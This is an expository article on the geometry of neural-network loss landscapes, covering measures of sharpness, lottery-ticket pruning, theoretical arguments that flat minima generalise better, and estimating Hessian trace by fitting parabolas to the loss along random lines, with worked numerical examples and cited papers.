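# Flat and sharp minima in deep networks: estimating curvature along random lines

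## Loss, curvature and pruning: the basic ideas

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. An image classifier, for example, takes in the brightness of every pixel and uses its weights to compute a score for each possible label. Training is a search for weights that make these scores agree with the labels people have already given to a set of examples. The loss measures how much the scores and labels disagree, so lower is better. The training loss is the average loss over the training examples, and the test loss is the average over examples not used in training.

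The generalisation gap is test loss minus training loss. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to estimate how much worse a network does on new data from the same source. A network with a training loss of 0.05 and a test loss of 0.35 has a gap of 0.30. A bad network can also have a small gap, since one that has learned nothing does about equally badly on both sets.

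Once the training examples are fixed, the loss depends only on the weights. We write w for the list of all N weights and L(w) for the loss. If there are only two weights, we can picture them as map coordinates and the loss as altitude, which is why L is called the loss landscape. Real networks have far more weights, such as about 266,000 in a small classifier of handwritten digits or billions in a large language model.

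The gradient is the list of N slopes of this terrain, one per weight, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent takes repeated small steps in the opposite direction, and the learning rate sets their size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. A point where the gradient is zero may be a minimum, where no nearby point has a lower loss, or a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, as at a mountain pass.

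Training usually ends near a minimum of the loss, though seldom exactly at one. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Many researchers have expected networks at flat minima to generalise better. Testing this requires measuring flatness, which can be done in more than one way.

### Curvature at a minimum

Take a landscape with only two weights, x and y:

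L(x, y) = ½(100x² + y²)

The minimum is at x = y = 0, where the loss is zero. A step of 0.1 along x raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. The same step along y raises it by 0.005, a hundred times less. The slope at the minimum is zero in both directions, so the difference comes from the curvature, or second derivative, which is the rate at which the slope changes. The curvature is 100 along x and 1 along y.

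The Hessian, H, is the N by N matrix of all the second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes when weight j moves. In the example, H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere because the valley lies along the axes. Rotating the valley by 45 degrees leaves its shape unchanged, but both diagonal entries become 50.5 and both off-diagonal entries become 49.5 or −49.5, depending on the direction of rotation.

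Eigenvalues describe the valley's shape regardless of that position. Any Hessian has a set of N perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors, with no cross terms between them, and the eigenvalues are the curvatures in those directions. Both versions of the valley have eigenvalues 100 and 1, so the top eigenvalue, the curvature in the steepest direction, is 100, and the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, is 101. The trace also equals the sum of the diagonal entries of H, whichever way the valley lies (50.5 + 50.5 is again 101), so it is much easier to estimate than the individual eigenvalues.

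No eigenvalue is negative at a minimum. If the example is changed to ½(100x² − y²), the eigenvalues are 100 and −1, the loss falls along y, and the point is a saddle. *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) describes saddles by their index, the number of negative eigenvalues, which is one here. The trace of this saddle is 99, close to that of the minimum, so a large positive trace does not rule out a downhill direction. Eigenvalues can also be zero. When a network has more weights than its task requires, some combination of them can often change without affecting the loss. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) accordingly treats the minima as a connected surface. The curvature along such a surface is zero, and only the directions leading off it contribute to the trace.

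For a landscape of any smooth shape, the second-order expansion gives the loss after a small displacement δ of the weights:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient. At a minimum w\* it is zero, and in the directions of the eigenvectors the rest becomes a plain sum:

L(w\* + δ) ≈ L(w\*) + ½(λ₁δ₁² + λ₂δ₂² + … + λ_Nδ_N²)

where λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue and δᵢ the part of the displacement along its eigenvector. For the two-weight valley this is exact. For a network it leaves out terms that grow with the cube of the step or faster, so it holds close to the minimum and fails at some distance that varies from one network to another.

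Now add random noise to every weight, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The product δᵢδⱼ averages zero for two different weights and σ² for a weight with itself, so the average rise in loss is

E[L(w + δ)] − L(w) ≈ ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ E[δᵢδⱼ]

= ½σ² Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ = ½σ² × trace(H)

In the example, noise of σ = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.505 on average. The gradient term averages to zero because the noise pushes each weight up as often as down, so the identity still holds when training stops a little short of the minimum.

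This identity can also be used in reverse to estimate the trace without second derivatives, by averaging the rise in loss over many random perturbations of the weights, doubling it and dividing by σ². For the digit classifier with 266,000 weights, H would have about 70 billion entries, too many to write out in practice. Programs can multiply H by a chosen vector without storing H, and repeated multiplication finds the top eigenvalue, but this also takes a lot of computation. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can take up to hundreds of iterations and that most studies have stayed at around 10 million weights. Fitting a parabola to the loss along a random direction is another way to estimate the trace from loss values alone.

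### Four meanings of sharpness

The table of terms in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a warning that works may define sharpness differently. Most of the literature uses one of four definitions.

- **Top eigenvalue.** Zhou and colleagues use this one, and so do Kalra and colleagues. It has a direct meaning for training. In the two-weight valley, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − 100η. If η is above 0.02, which is 2 divided by the top eigenvalue, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last.
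- **Trace.** Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, define sharpness this way.
- **Average rise at a stated noise level σ.** This is the quantity in the derivation above, without the assumption that σ is small.
- **Worst rise within a stated radius ρ.** Here one searches for the displacement of length at most ρ that raises the loss most.

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) derive how the average and worst rise in loss behave as the perturbation shrinks. In the plain case, at a minimum, the average rise tends to ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian, and the worst rise tends to ½ρ² times its top eigenvalue.

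Those two can disagree. We can see this by comparing minimum A, the valley described above, with minimum B, a round bowl with the loss ½(60x² + 60y²).

| Measure | Minimum A | Minimum B | Sharper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | 100 | 60 | A |
| Trace | 101 | 120 | B |
| Average rise, σ = 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.600 | B |
| Worst rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | A |

A is steep in one direction and nearly level in the other, while B is moderately steep in every direction. Both rankings are correct, but one is based on the most damaging push and the other on a typical push.

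The trace and the top eigenvalue can differ more when a network has more weights. Xu and colleagues call the trace a reliable proxy for stability because the top eigenvalue lies between the trace divided by the number of weights and the trace itself. These bounds are tight enough to be useful for two weights, but with 266,000 weights, two minima with the same trace could have top eigenvalues that differ by a factor of up to 266,000. The bounds alone therefore don't guarantee that the two measures will rank real networks in the same order.

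The choice also affects training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) seeks weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Wen and colleagues ran versions of it on a toy landscape with four weights and a surface of zero-loss minima, along which the two curvatures varied. Both versions reduced sharpness, but they settled at different minima. The version that computed its gradient from all the data settled where the top eigenvalue was smallest, while the version that used one example at a time settled where the trace was smallest.

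For the two measures with a stated size, the choice of size can decide which minimum ranks as flatter. Take the losses 5x² and 1000x⁴, each with one weight and a minimum at zero. The curvature at the minimum is 10 for 5x² and 0 for 1000x⁴, so 1000x⁴ is perfectly flat by either Hessian measure. It is also flatter at a step of 0.05, where it rises by about 0.006 and 5x² rises by 0.0125. At a step of 0.1 the order is reversed, because 1000x⁴ rises by 0.1 and 5x² by only 0.05. The loss 1000x⁴ is nearly level close to zero but steep further out, and a measurement taken only close to zero misses the steep part.

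Sharpness values from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers perturb the weights differently. Wen and colleagues scale each random displacement to a fixed total length ρ, whereas the derivation above gives every weight noise of the same standard deviation σ. For small perturbations, the fixed length yields ½ρ² times the trace divided by N, the number of weights, so when ρ equals σ, this result is smaller by a factor of N. Andriushchenko and colleagues mostly perturb each weight in proportion to its size, a variant called adaptive sharpness. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) reports the worst rise in loss within an ordinary sphere and within a region that limits how much the change to each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. These regions contain different displacements even at the same nominal radius.

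### Pruning

Pruning removes weights from a network by setting them to zero and keeping them there. The mask, m, is a list of N ones and zeros that records which weights stay. Multiplying each weight by its entry in the mask gives the pruned network, m ⊙ w. Sparsity is the fraction of weights set to zero, so a network that keeps a tenth of its weights has a sparsity of 90%. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) uses the word for the fraction that remains, so older figures need to be read with care.

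The most common way to choose the mask is by magnitude, which means removing the weights closest to zero. Removing a weight of size 0.1 moves the network 0.1 along that weight's axis in the loss landscape. In the two-weight valley, a step of that size from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5 or 0.005, depending on the axis, but the magnitude rule doesn't account for this difference.

One-shot pruning trains the network once and removes the whole quota together. Iterative magnitude pruning spreads the removal over many rounds:

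1. Train the network to the end.
2. Remove the smallest surviving weights, typically 20% of them.
3. Reset the rest to the values they had at an earlier point, in the original version the random values from before training.
4. Train again with the mask in place, and repeat until the network is sparse enough.

Removing 20% of the remaining weights each round brings sparsity to 49% after three rounds, 89% after ten and 96.5% after fifteen. The method is slow because every round involves a full training run, but it reaches higher sparsity at a given accuracy. Arora and Teuscher (2025) explain in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* that one-shot pruning tends to collapse when the share of weights to be removed is very large, often because it removes every weight in a layer.

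Frankle and Carbin's new step was to reset each surviving weight to its own original value before training the sparse network. Earlier sparse networks trained from scratch had done worse than the dense networks they came from, but with this reset they could do as well. Frankle and Carbin called a subnetwork a winning ticket if, when trained alone from its original starting values, it matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. They hypothesised that dense, randomly initialised networks contain winning tickets.

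On the 266,000-weight digit classifier, tickets at 79% sparsity reached their lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out examples used to decide when to stop) 38% earlier than the full network. Test accuracy peaked at about 86% sparsity and fell back to the full network's level only at about 96%. When Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random starting values, accuracy began to drop at 79% sparsity instead of 97%, so the mask alone does not make a winning ticket. Nearly all the networks fitted the training set perfectly by the end, but the tickets did slightly better on test data. They therefore had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, though this does not show a smaller gap in loss.

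The original method does not work on larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The pruned network's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points below the full network's, about as low as that of a network pruned at random. They then tried a variant called rewinding, which resets the weights to their values from early in training. Values from about 5% of the way through training were enough to restore full accuracy for ResNet-50, and 1 to 2% was enough for two smaller networks. Because the surviving weights no longer start from random values, Frankle and colleagues call these subnetworks "matching" instead of using the lottery metaphor.

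Rewinding preserves accuracy well at high sparsity, but it is slow. Arora and Teuscher pruned ResNet-20, a small image classifier, until 1.4% of its weights remained. Iterative pruning with rewinding took 3,058 passes through the training data and reached 80.9% accuracy. Three methods that choose the mask before training took about 160 passes and reached between 63% and 70%. Their method, which searches for the whole mask at once early in training, took 320 passes and reached 80.3%. With only 0.7% of the weights left, it reached 74.0%, while rewinding reached 68.3%.

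## Why flat minima might generalise better

Four arguments suggest that flat minima generalise better. They start from different premises and do not all support the same measure of flatness.

### New data as a shift of the landscape

If the test loss curve is the training loss curve shifted slightly sideways, then the minimum that training reaches lies a little way up the side of the test loss curve. The test loss there is barely above its own minimum if the curve is flat, but much higher if it is sharp. In the two-weight valley ½(100x² + y²), a shift along x raises the test loss a hundred times as much as the same shift along y.

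New data brings new inputs and labels, however, and leaves the weights where they are, so the sideways move needs a justification. One comes from the network's first layer, which multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. Suppose a test input x + ε lies close to a training input x. Then

(W + Wεxᵀ/‖x‖²) x = W(x + ε)

so changing the input by ε has exactly the same effect as a certain small change to W. If the loss at x tolerates that change of weights, it also tolerates the change of input, provided the correct label stays the same.

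The equivalent change of weights depends on x and ε, so no single change reproduces a whole test set. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, averages over the training examples instead. For square loss, at a minimum where the training loss is zero, the trace of the Hessian equals the average squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. The first layer relates this gradient to the gradient with respect to the input. The average squared input gradient is therefore at most the trace times (‖W‖/ρ)², where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector and ρ is the length of the shortest training input. Miyagawa's version has one more constant, because it first removes the rescalings that alter curvature without altering the function. A small trace means that the output changes slowly, on average, around the training inputs.

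That is only useful if test inputs lie near training inputs. If each input ranges from 0 to 1, five points are enough to come within 0.1 of every value of one input, but covering ten inputs equally closely takes 5¹⁰ points, or nearly 10 million. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, show that flatness approximates the generalisation gap if the data are representative in one of the network's inner layers and the labels there are locally constant. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, object that these conditions rule out regression and noisy labels, and that the resulting bound is vacuous when there are only about as many examples as input dimensions.

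Another justification is that a different sample of training data would have put the minimum somewhere else. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, recall the classical large-sample result that the displacement between the training minimum and the minimum for the whole population has covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n, where n is the number of examples and C measures how much the gradient varies from example to example. This undermines the drawing of the two curves, which keeps the shift fixed while the curvature varies, because in the formula the minimum shifts further along flat directions.

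If the network's predicted probabilities match the true ones, and some technical conditions hold, C equals H and the covariance is H⁻¹/n. With 1,000 examples, the typical shift in the valley is then 0.003 along x and 0.03 along y. The shift along x raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.00001 = 0.0005, and the shift along y raises it by ½ × 1 × 0.001 = 0.0005. The increase is the same in the steep and flat directions, so flatness no longer gives an advantage.

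More generally, the expected gap is Tr(H⁻¹C)/n, a formula called the Takeuchi information criterion. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) conclude in *On the interplay between noise and curvature* that the gap cannot be estimated from curvature alone, because curvature contains no information about the size or direction of the difference between training and test data. For example, if the two sets were identical, the gap would be zero however sharp the minimum was.

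Shoham and colleagues recover a role for flatness by including weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The penalty holds the weights in place along directions where the data barely constrain them. Under the same conditions as before, the expected gap becomes the soft rank of the Hessian divided by n:

soft rank = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

where α is the strength of the weight decay. With α = 1, the valley scores 0.99 + 0.50 = 1.49, while the round bowl ½(60x² + 60y²) scores 1.97. Making the valley's steep side a hundred times steeper adds only 0.01 to its score, although it raises the trace from 101 to 10,001. On this account, what matters is how many directions are flat compared with the weight decay, and the steepness of the others hardly counts. For networks that make confident mistakes, the formula has an extra factor, and Shoham and colleagues argue that training data alone cannot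 reveal its value.

### Counting the bits in the weights

The second argument treats a trained network as a compressed message. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagine a sender who knows the inputs and labels and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the weights, then the corrections that turn the network's outputs into the right labels. The minimum description length principle favours the network with the shortest total message, on the grounds that a network that memorises its examples needs about as much information in its weights as there is in the labels.

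Weights at a flat minimum take fewer bits to describe because they can be rounded more coarsely. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994) define a box around the weights inside which the error stays below a tolerable level. If weight i can move by Δᵢ in either direction, they count −log₂ Δᵢ bits for it.

In the earlier two-weight valley, suppose both weights lie between −1 and 1 and the loss may rise by 0.01, half of it from each weight. The tolerance is 0.01 along x, since ½ × 100 × 0.01² = 0.005, and 0.1 along y. The sender must therefore pick out one of 100 intervals for x, which takes 6.6 bits, and one of 10 for y, which takes 3.3, for a total of about 10 bits. For the round bowl, both tolerances are 0.013 and the total is 12.6 bits.

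The valley has the shorter description even though its top eigenvalue is higher. Each fourfold increase in a curvature halves the tolerance and adds one bit, so the total depends on the product of the curvatures, which is the determinant of the Hessian. The determinant is 100 for the valley and 3,600 for the bowl. Description length therefore measures flatness by the determinant rather than by the trace or the top eigenvalue.

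A list of the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits takes about 199,000 bits. The classifier has 266,000 weights, so even one bit per weight would exceed that limit. To stay within it, most of the weights would have to take almost no bits to describe.

Hinton and van Camp show how a weight that tolerates imprecision can be sent in fewer bits. Their sender holds a probability distribution Q for each weight instead of a single value, and uses a string of random bits to pick a precise value from it. Sending that value takes many bits. But once the receiver has all the labels, he can run the same learning algorithm, reconstruct Q and work out which random bits the sender used. Because he recovers those bits too, they are subtracted from the message length. The average length that remains is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), a measure of how far Q is from the prior P that both sides agreed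 on. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 2.8 bits. Increasing its standard deviation to 0.2 reduces this to 1.8 bits. A weight whose distribution equals the prior takes no bits.

A short description does not guarantee good predictions. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber say their argument requires that minima of the training error lie close to weights that also suit the true relation between inputs and outputs, and that a model of that relation does not need every weight to be exact. The second requirement is close to assuming that the right answer is itself flat. Takeishi (2026) uses the same description-length argument in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* and also acknowledges that the benefit cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions about the data and the architecture.

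Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also tested the idea by training ten pairs of networks on 200 noisy points, in a task where no method can misclassify fewer than 9.27% of new cases. Ordinary training gave error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and their search for flat minima gave rates 0 to 0.25 points above it. But their method also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the improvement may have come from the smaller network.

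### Evidence and volume

A Bayesian argument also leads to the determinant. A Bayesian chooses a prior over the weights before seeing any data. The evidence is the probability of the training labels, averaged over all weights in proportion to the prior. A basin contributes a lot to this average if it fits the data well, lies where the prior is dense and is wide. Near a minimum, width contributes a factor of one over the square root of the determinant. If the valley and the bowl have the same loss at the bottom and the same prior density, the valley's contribution is √(3,600/100) = 6 times larger. A factor of 6 is 2.6 bits, the same as the difference between the two messages above. Shoham and colleagues trace the use of the log determinant in neural networks to David MacKay's work of 1992.

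High evidence means that the prior and the architecture together made the training labels likely. This is a reason to expect a low test loss only if the prior also gives reasonable probability to the functions that the real task involves. People use a Gaussian prior on weights mostly for convenience, and few would defend it as an expression of what they believe about images.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) distinguishes the flat minima hypothesis, that flat minima generalise better, from the volume hypothesis, that gradient descent tends to find minima of large volume. The argument for the volume hypothesis rests on the number of dimensions. A basin twice as wide in each of N dimensions has 2ᴺ times the volume, and for a network with 266,000 weights that factor has about 80,000 digits. The volume hypothesis could be true even if the largest basins generalised badly.

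Fan and colleagues found sharp minima that generalised better than flatter ones. They trained networks on different fractions of a dataset and measured the basin around each network in the loss landscape of the smallest fraction. A network trained on all 60,000 digits also fits any 600 of them, so it sits at a minimum of the loss landscape for those 600 too. Its basin there was far smaller than that of a network trained on the 600 alone, yet it generalised much better. Training on the small set never reached such minima. On both digits and small colour photographs, gradient descent favoured large basins even though some smaller ones generalised better.

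In other comparisons, by contrast, minima with larger basins generalised better. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled examples to the training set, the resulting minima had smaller basins and generalised worse. Basin volume also rose with test accuracy when they varied only the batch size. The relation between flatness and generalisation seems to depend on how the minima were produced.

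The volume hypothesis also had exceptions. On a task with spiral-shaped classes and on modular arithmetic, the basins that training found were smaller than those of networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins of one kind may together take up more volume than a few large ones. If so, the hypothesis could still hold, but it would be harder to test by measuring one basin at a time.

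The measurements are sensitive to which directions are sampled. Fan and colleagues followed 500 random directions from each minimum until the training loss crossed a threshold, then averaged the Nth power of the distances, where N is the number of weights. With 266,000 weights, a direction that reaches 1% further counts more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ times as much, so the longest one determines the average. They say that the differences between basins were larger than the resulting errors, and that as few as 50 directions gave the same trends.

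Training may also favour flat minima for a reason unrelated to volume. Miyagawa considers SGD close to a minimum with zero square loss. If SGD is stable there, meaning that its steps do not increase the average squared distance from the minimum, then the trace, with the rescalings removed, is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η the learning rate. A batch size of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1 give a limit of 100, so SGD with these settings would not be stable at sharper minima.

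### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") turns the trade-off between fit and description length into a guarantee. Fix a prior P over the weights before seeing the data, and take a loss that always lies between 0 and 1. One widely used form of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, every distribution Q satisfies

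E_Q[test loss] ≤ E_Q[training loss] + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

If P is N(0, σ²I), a Gaussian centred on zero, and Q is N(w, σ²I), the trained weights plus noise of the same size, then the KL divergence between them is ‖w‖²/(2σ²). This is also Hinton and van Camp's description length of the weights.

With 50,000 examples, ‖w‖² = 100 and 95% confidence, the logarithm is 9.1. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the divergence from 5,000 to 1,250 and the square root from 0.22 to 0.11, so a network that tolerates twice the noise has about half the complexity term.

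Flatness affects the first term on the right, the training loss averaged over the noise. By the noise identity, this average exceeds the loss at w by about ½σ² times the trace. The table compares two networks with zero training loss and the same weight norm.

| Trace of the Hessian | σ | Average rise | Complexity term | Bound on test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.224 | 0.229 |
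| 1 | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.112 | 0.132 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.224 | 0.274 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.112 | 0.312 |

The larger noise improves the bound for the flatter network and worsens it for the sharper one. But the complexity term depends on the size of the weights relative to the noise, so a curvature reported without the weight norm does not determine the bound. If the flatter network's weights were twice as large, with ‖w‖² = 400, its complexity term at σ = 0.2 would be back at 0.224. The version that Takeishi proves for sharpness-aware minimisation replaces the average rise with the worst rise within a radius, but its complexity term also grows with the squared norm of the weights.

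A smaller upper bound also does not guarantee a smaller test loss. A flatter network with a bound of 0.132 could have a true test loss of 0.12, while a sharper network with a bound of 0.274 could have a true test loss of 0.03. Strictly, the bound applies to the average loss over noisy copies of the network, not to the loss of the network someone would use.

The numbers above are also favourable to the method. If the 266,000-weight classifier had ‖w‖² = 100, its typical weight would be 0.02, much smaller than noise of 0.1. Noise of 0.01 is more plausible, but the complexity term is then 2.2, which makes the bound uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

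### When the flattest networks provably generalise

Rescaling can make a bad network flatter without changing what it computes, which is a problem for any theorem that says flat minima generalise. Vardhan and colleagues address this by asking how far the flattening can go. They study networks with one hidden layer and homogeneous activations, for which multiplying a unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by a fixed power c of that number. ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, has c = 1. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels follow a multi-index model, meaning that they depend on only a few input directions. There are about as many examples as input dimensions and at least as many hidden units as examples. The networks are interpolators, meaning that they fit the training data exactly, and flatness is measured by the trace of the Hessian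 of the square loss.

Vardhan and colleagues first derive a lower bound on the trace of any interpolator. They then consider bad interpolators whose hidden units are nearly orthogonal to the directions that determine the labels. Even after the rescaling that minimises their trace, these networks have a trace at least about n^(c/(c+1)) times the lower bound, where n is the number of examples. For ReLU, c = 1, so with 10,000 examples the factor is 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

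Other interpolators that generalise badly might still reach the floor. Under stronger assumptions, a second theorem shows that every network whose trace is within a constant factor of the floor generalises, with excess test loss that shrinks as n grows. The labels must come from a sum of functions that each depend on one direction in the input, a small enough network of the same type must be able to reproduce them almost perfectly, and label noise must be tiny. With 10,000 examples and 20,000 hidden units, the noise may be no more than roughly 0.00007 on labels of size about 1. The guaranteed rate can also be slow. If the noise meets its condition by a margin of only n^(−0.1), the bound on the excess loss also falls as n^(−0.1), so 10,000 times as many examples reduce it by a factor of 2.5.

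The theorems depend on these assumptions. Vardhan and colleagues discuss earlier counterexamples with discrete inputs in which some of the flattest interpolators generalise badly. In their own experiments, with 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units, lower trace was associated with lower test loss when the labels depended on five directions. The association was weak with ReLU units and a single direction, and the flattest solution had a high test loss when no network of this type could approximate the target. The theorems also cover only the flattest networks, so they do not imply that the flatter of two ordinary networks generalises better. No training method is guaranteed to find the flattest networks in this setting.

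The choice of square loss matters as well, since most classifiers use the logistic loss or its multiclass version. The curvature of the logistic loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. It falls from 0.25 at an output of 0, where p = 0.5, to 0.00005 at an output of 10. A network can therefore become flat just by making more confident predictions. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, prove that for any set of labels, including random ones, there are networks that fit every label and have a top eigenvalue arbitrarily close to zero. Their networks have a single input, and with square loss such networks must be sharp if they interpolate noisy labels. For the logistic loss, they obtain generalisation guarantees only when the weights stay bounded or, under further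 assumptions, within the range of inputs where the predictions remain uncertain.

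## Fitting a parabola to the loss along a random line

A network's loss depends on all N of its weights, but along a straight line through the trained weights it depends only on position along the line. Close to a minimum, the graph of the loss along this line is nearly a parabola, and the coefficient of the squared term gives the curvature of the loss in that direction.

### The procedure

A random line is the set of weights w + ξη, where η is a randomly drawn direction and ξ is the step along it. The curvature is measured as follows:

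1. Fix the trained weights w and switch off anything that makes the loss random, such as dropout, which disables random units during training.
2. Draw a direction η: N independent numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Choose a window from −r to r and a grid of evenly spaced steps ξ within it.
4. At each step, set the weights to w + ξη and compute the loss.
5. Fit a + bξ + cξ² to these losses by least squares, which means choosing the a, b and c that give the smallest sum of squared errors.
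6. Report 2c, the fitted curvature.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for several directions, and repeat the whole procedure for several networks trained from different random starting weights.

The factor of 2 is there because the second derivative of cξ² is 2c. Putting δ = ξη into the second-order expansion of the loss gives

L(w + ξη) ≈ L(w) + ξ gᵀη + ½ξ² ηᵀHη

so b estimates gᵀη, the slope along the line, and 2c estimates ηᵀHη, the curvature along it, whose average over Gaussian directions is the trace of the Hessian.

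On a grid that is symmetric about zero, the sums of ξ and ξ³ vanish, and the least-squares solution is short. With K grid points, and L(ξ) as shorthand for L(w + ξη),

b = Σ ξL(ξ) / Σ ξ²

c = (K Σ ξ²L(ξ) − Σ ξ² Σ L(ξ)) / (K Σ ξ⁴ − (Σ ξ²)²)

The smallest usable grid has the three points −r, 0 and r. The formulas then reduce to

b = (L(r) − L(−r)) / (2r)

c = (L(r) + L(−r) − 2L(0)) / (2r²)

Suppose that r = 0.1 and the three losses are L(−0.1) = 0.137, L(0) = 0.100 and L(0.1) = 0.143. Then

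c = (0.143 + 0.137 − 0.200) / 0.02 = 4

b = (0.143 − 0.137) / 0.2 = 0.03

The fitted curvature is 8 and the slope is 0.03. The parabola's lowest point is at ξ = −b/(2c), or about −0.004, where the loss is less than 0.0001 below L(0), so the network is almost exactly at a minimum along this line.

A one-sided estimate, (L(r) − L(0))/r², takes less compute but mixes the slope into the curvature. In the example, it gives 4.3 on the right and 3.7 on the left instead of 4. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) uses this estimate with directions of length 1, and Cheng and colleagues use a version in which the noise on each weight depends on the weight's size. Both average over many directions, so the slope cancels, as it does in the noise identity. With only a few directions, the slope does not cancel fully, and the remaining error, b/r per direction, grows as the window shrinks.

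### From drawing the curve to measuring it

Researchers first used straight lines through the loss landscape to visualize it. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, computed the loss along the line between a network's starting and trained weights to see whether training has to get past obstacles such as local minima. For most of their seven models, the loss fell smoothly along the line. A convolutional network had a low barrier near the start, and one generative model had a second minimum with a high loss. To check for small bumps they might have missed, they computed the loss at 200 points along the whole line, 200 along its first hundredth and 200 along its last hundredth, and found none. They described the experiments as "not intended to measure any specific quantitative property" of the loss.

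Some of these observations did not carry over to harder tasks. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) finds the smooth descent for handwritten digits, but for larger image datasets the loss stays on a plateau, and the network does no better than chance, until the point on the line is close to the trained weights. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) examines whether the shape of the loss along the line reflects test accuracy, and reports evidence both for and against.

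The line from the initial weights to the trained weights is also a very unusual direction. When Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a random plane through a solution as a control, the loss hardly varied. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) mainly uses random directions, rescaled to match the sizes of the network's filters (filter normalisation). It plots the loss around a trained network at 401 points per line. Ten random directions through the same nine-layer image classifier gave curves of nearly the same shape. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) plots the loss along ten random lines from each of two solutions, one from ordinary SGD and one from averaging the weights that SGD visited. The curves around the averaged weights were wider. Both papers compared widths by eye.

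Judging the width of a minimum by eye is risky because the apparent width depends on the range of the horizontal axis. Li and colleagues warn that plots without filter normalisation need a carefully chosen range. A fitted coefficient at least makes the comparison explicit. *Empirically explaining SGD from a line search perspective* (Mutschler and Zell, 2021) fitted parabolas along the directions in which SGD moved. Böttcher and Wheeler then used quadratic fits along random lines to estimate the trace of the Hessian.

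Böttcher and Wheeler (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks*, fit the parabola over 50 evenly spaced steps between −0.05 and 0.05. They tested this on two artificial landscapes with known traces of 0 and 600. The estimates approached the true values about as fast as those from the standard method, which uses second derivatives. Lange and Sprekeler (2023), in *Lottery Tickets in Evolutionary Optimization*, used a window twenty times as wide, from −1 to 1, to compare pruned networks trained by evolution and by gradient descent.

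### Which loss to measure

Lange and Sprekeler fitted the test loss, whereas Mutschler and Zell fitted the training loss. Training pushes the gradient of the training loss towards zero but does not directly reduce that of the test loss, so the test loss usually has its minimum elsewhere. This is one reason to keep the linear term in the fit. Omitting it would distort c on an asymmetric grid, but not on a symmetric one, where the formula for c does not contain b.

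A small slope along random lines does not show that w is a minimum of the test loss. The slope gᵀη has a standard deviation equal to the length of the gradient, however many weights there are, while the curvature term adds up contributions from every direction and can easily hide the slope. In Izmailov and colleagues' plots, the test error rose along all ten random directions from the SGD solution, even though it would have fallen on the way to the averaged weights.

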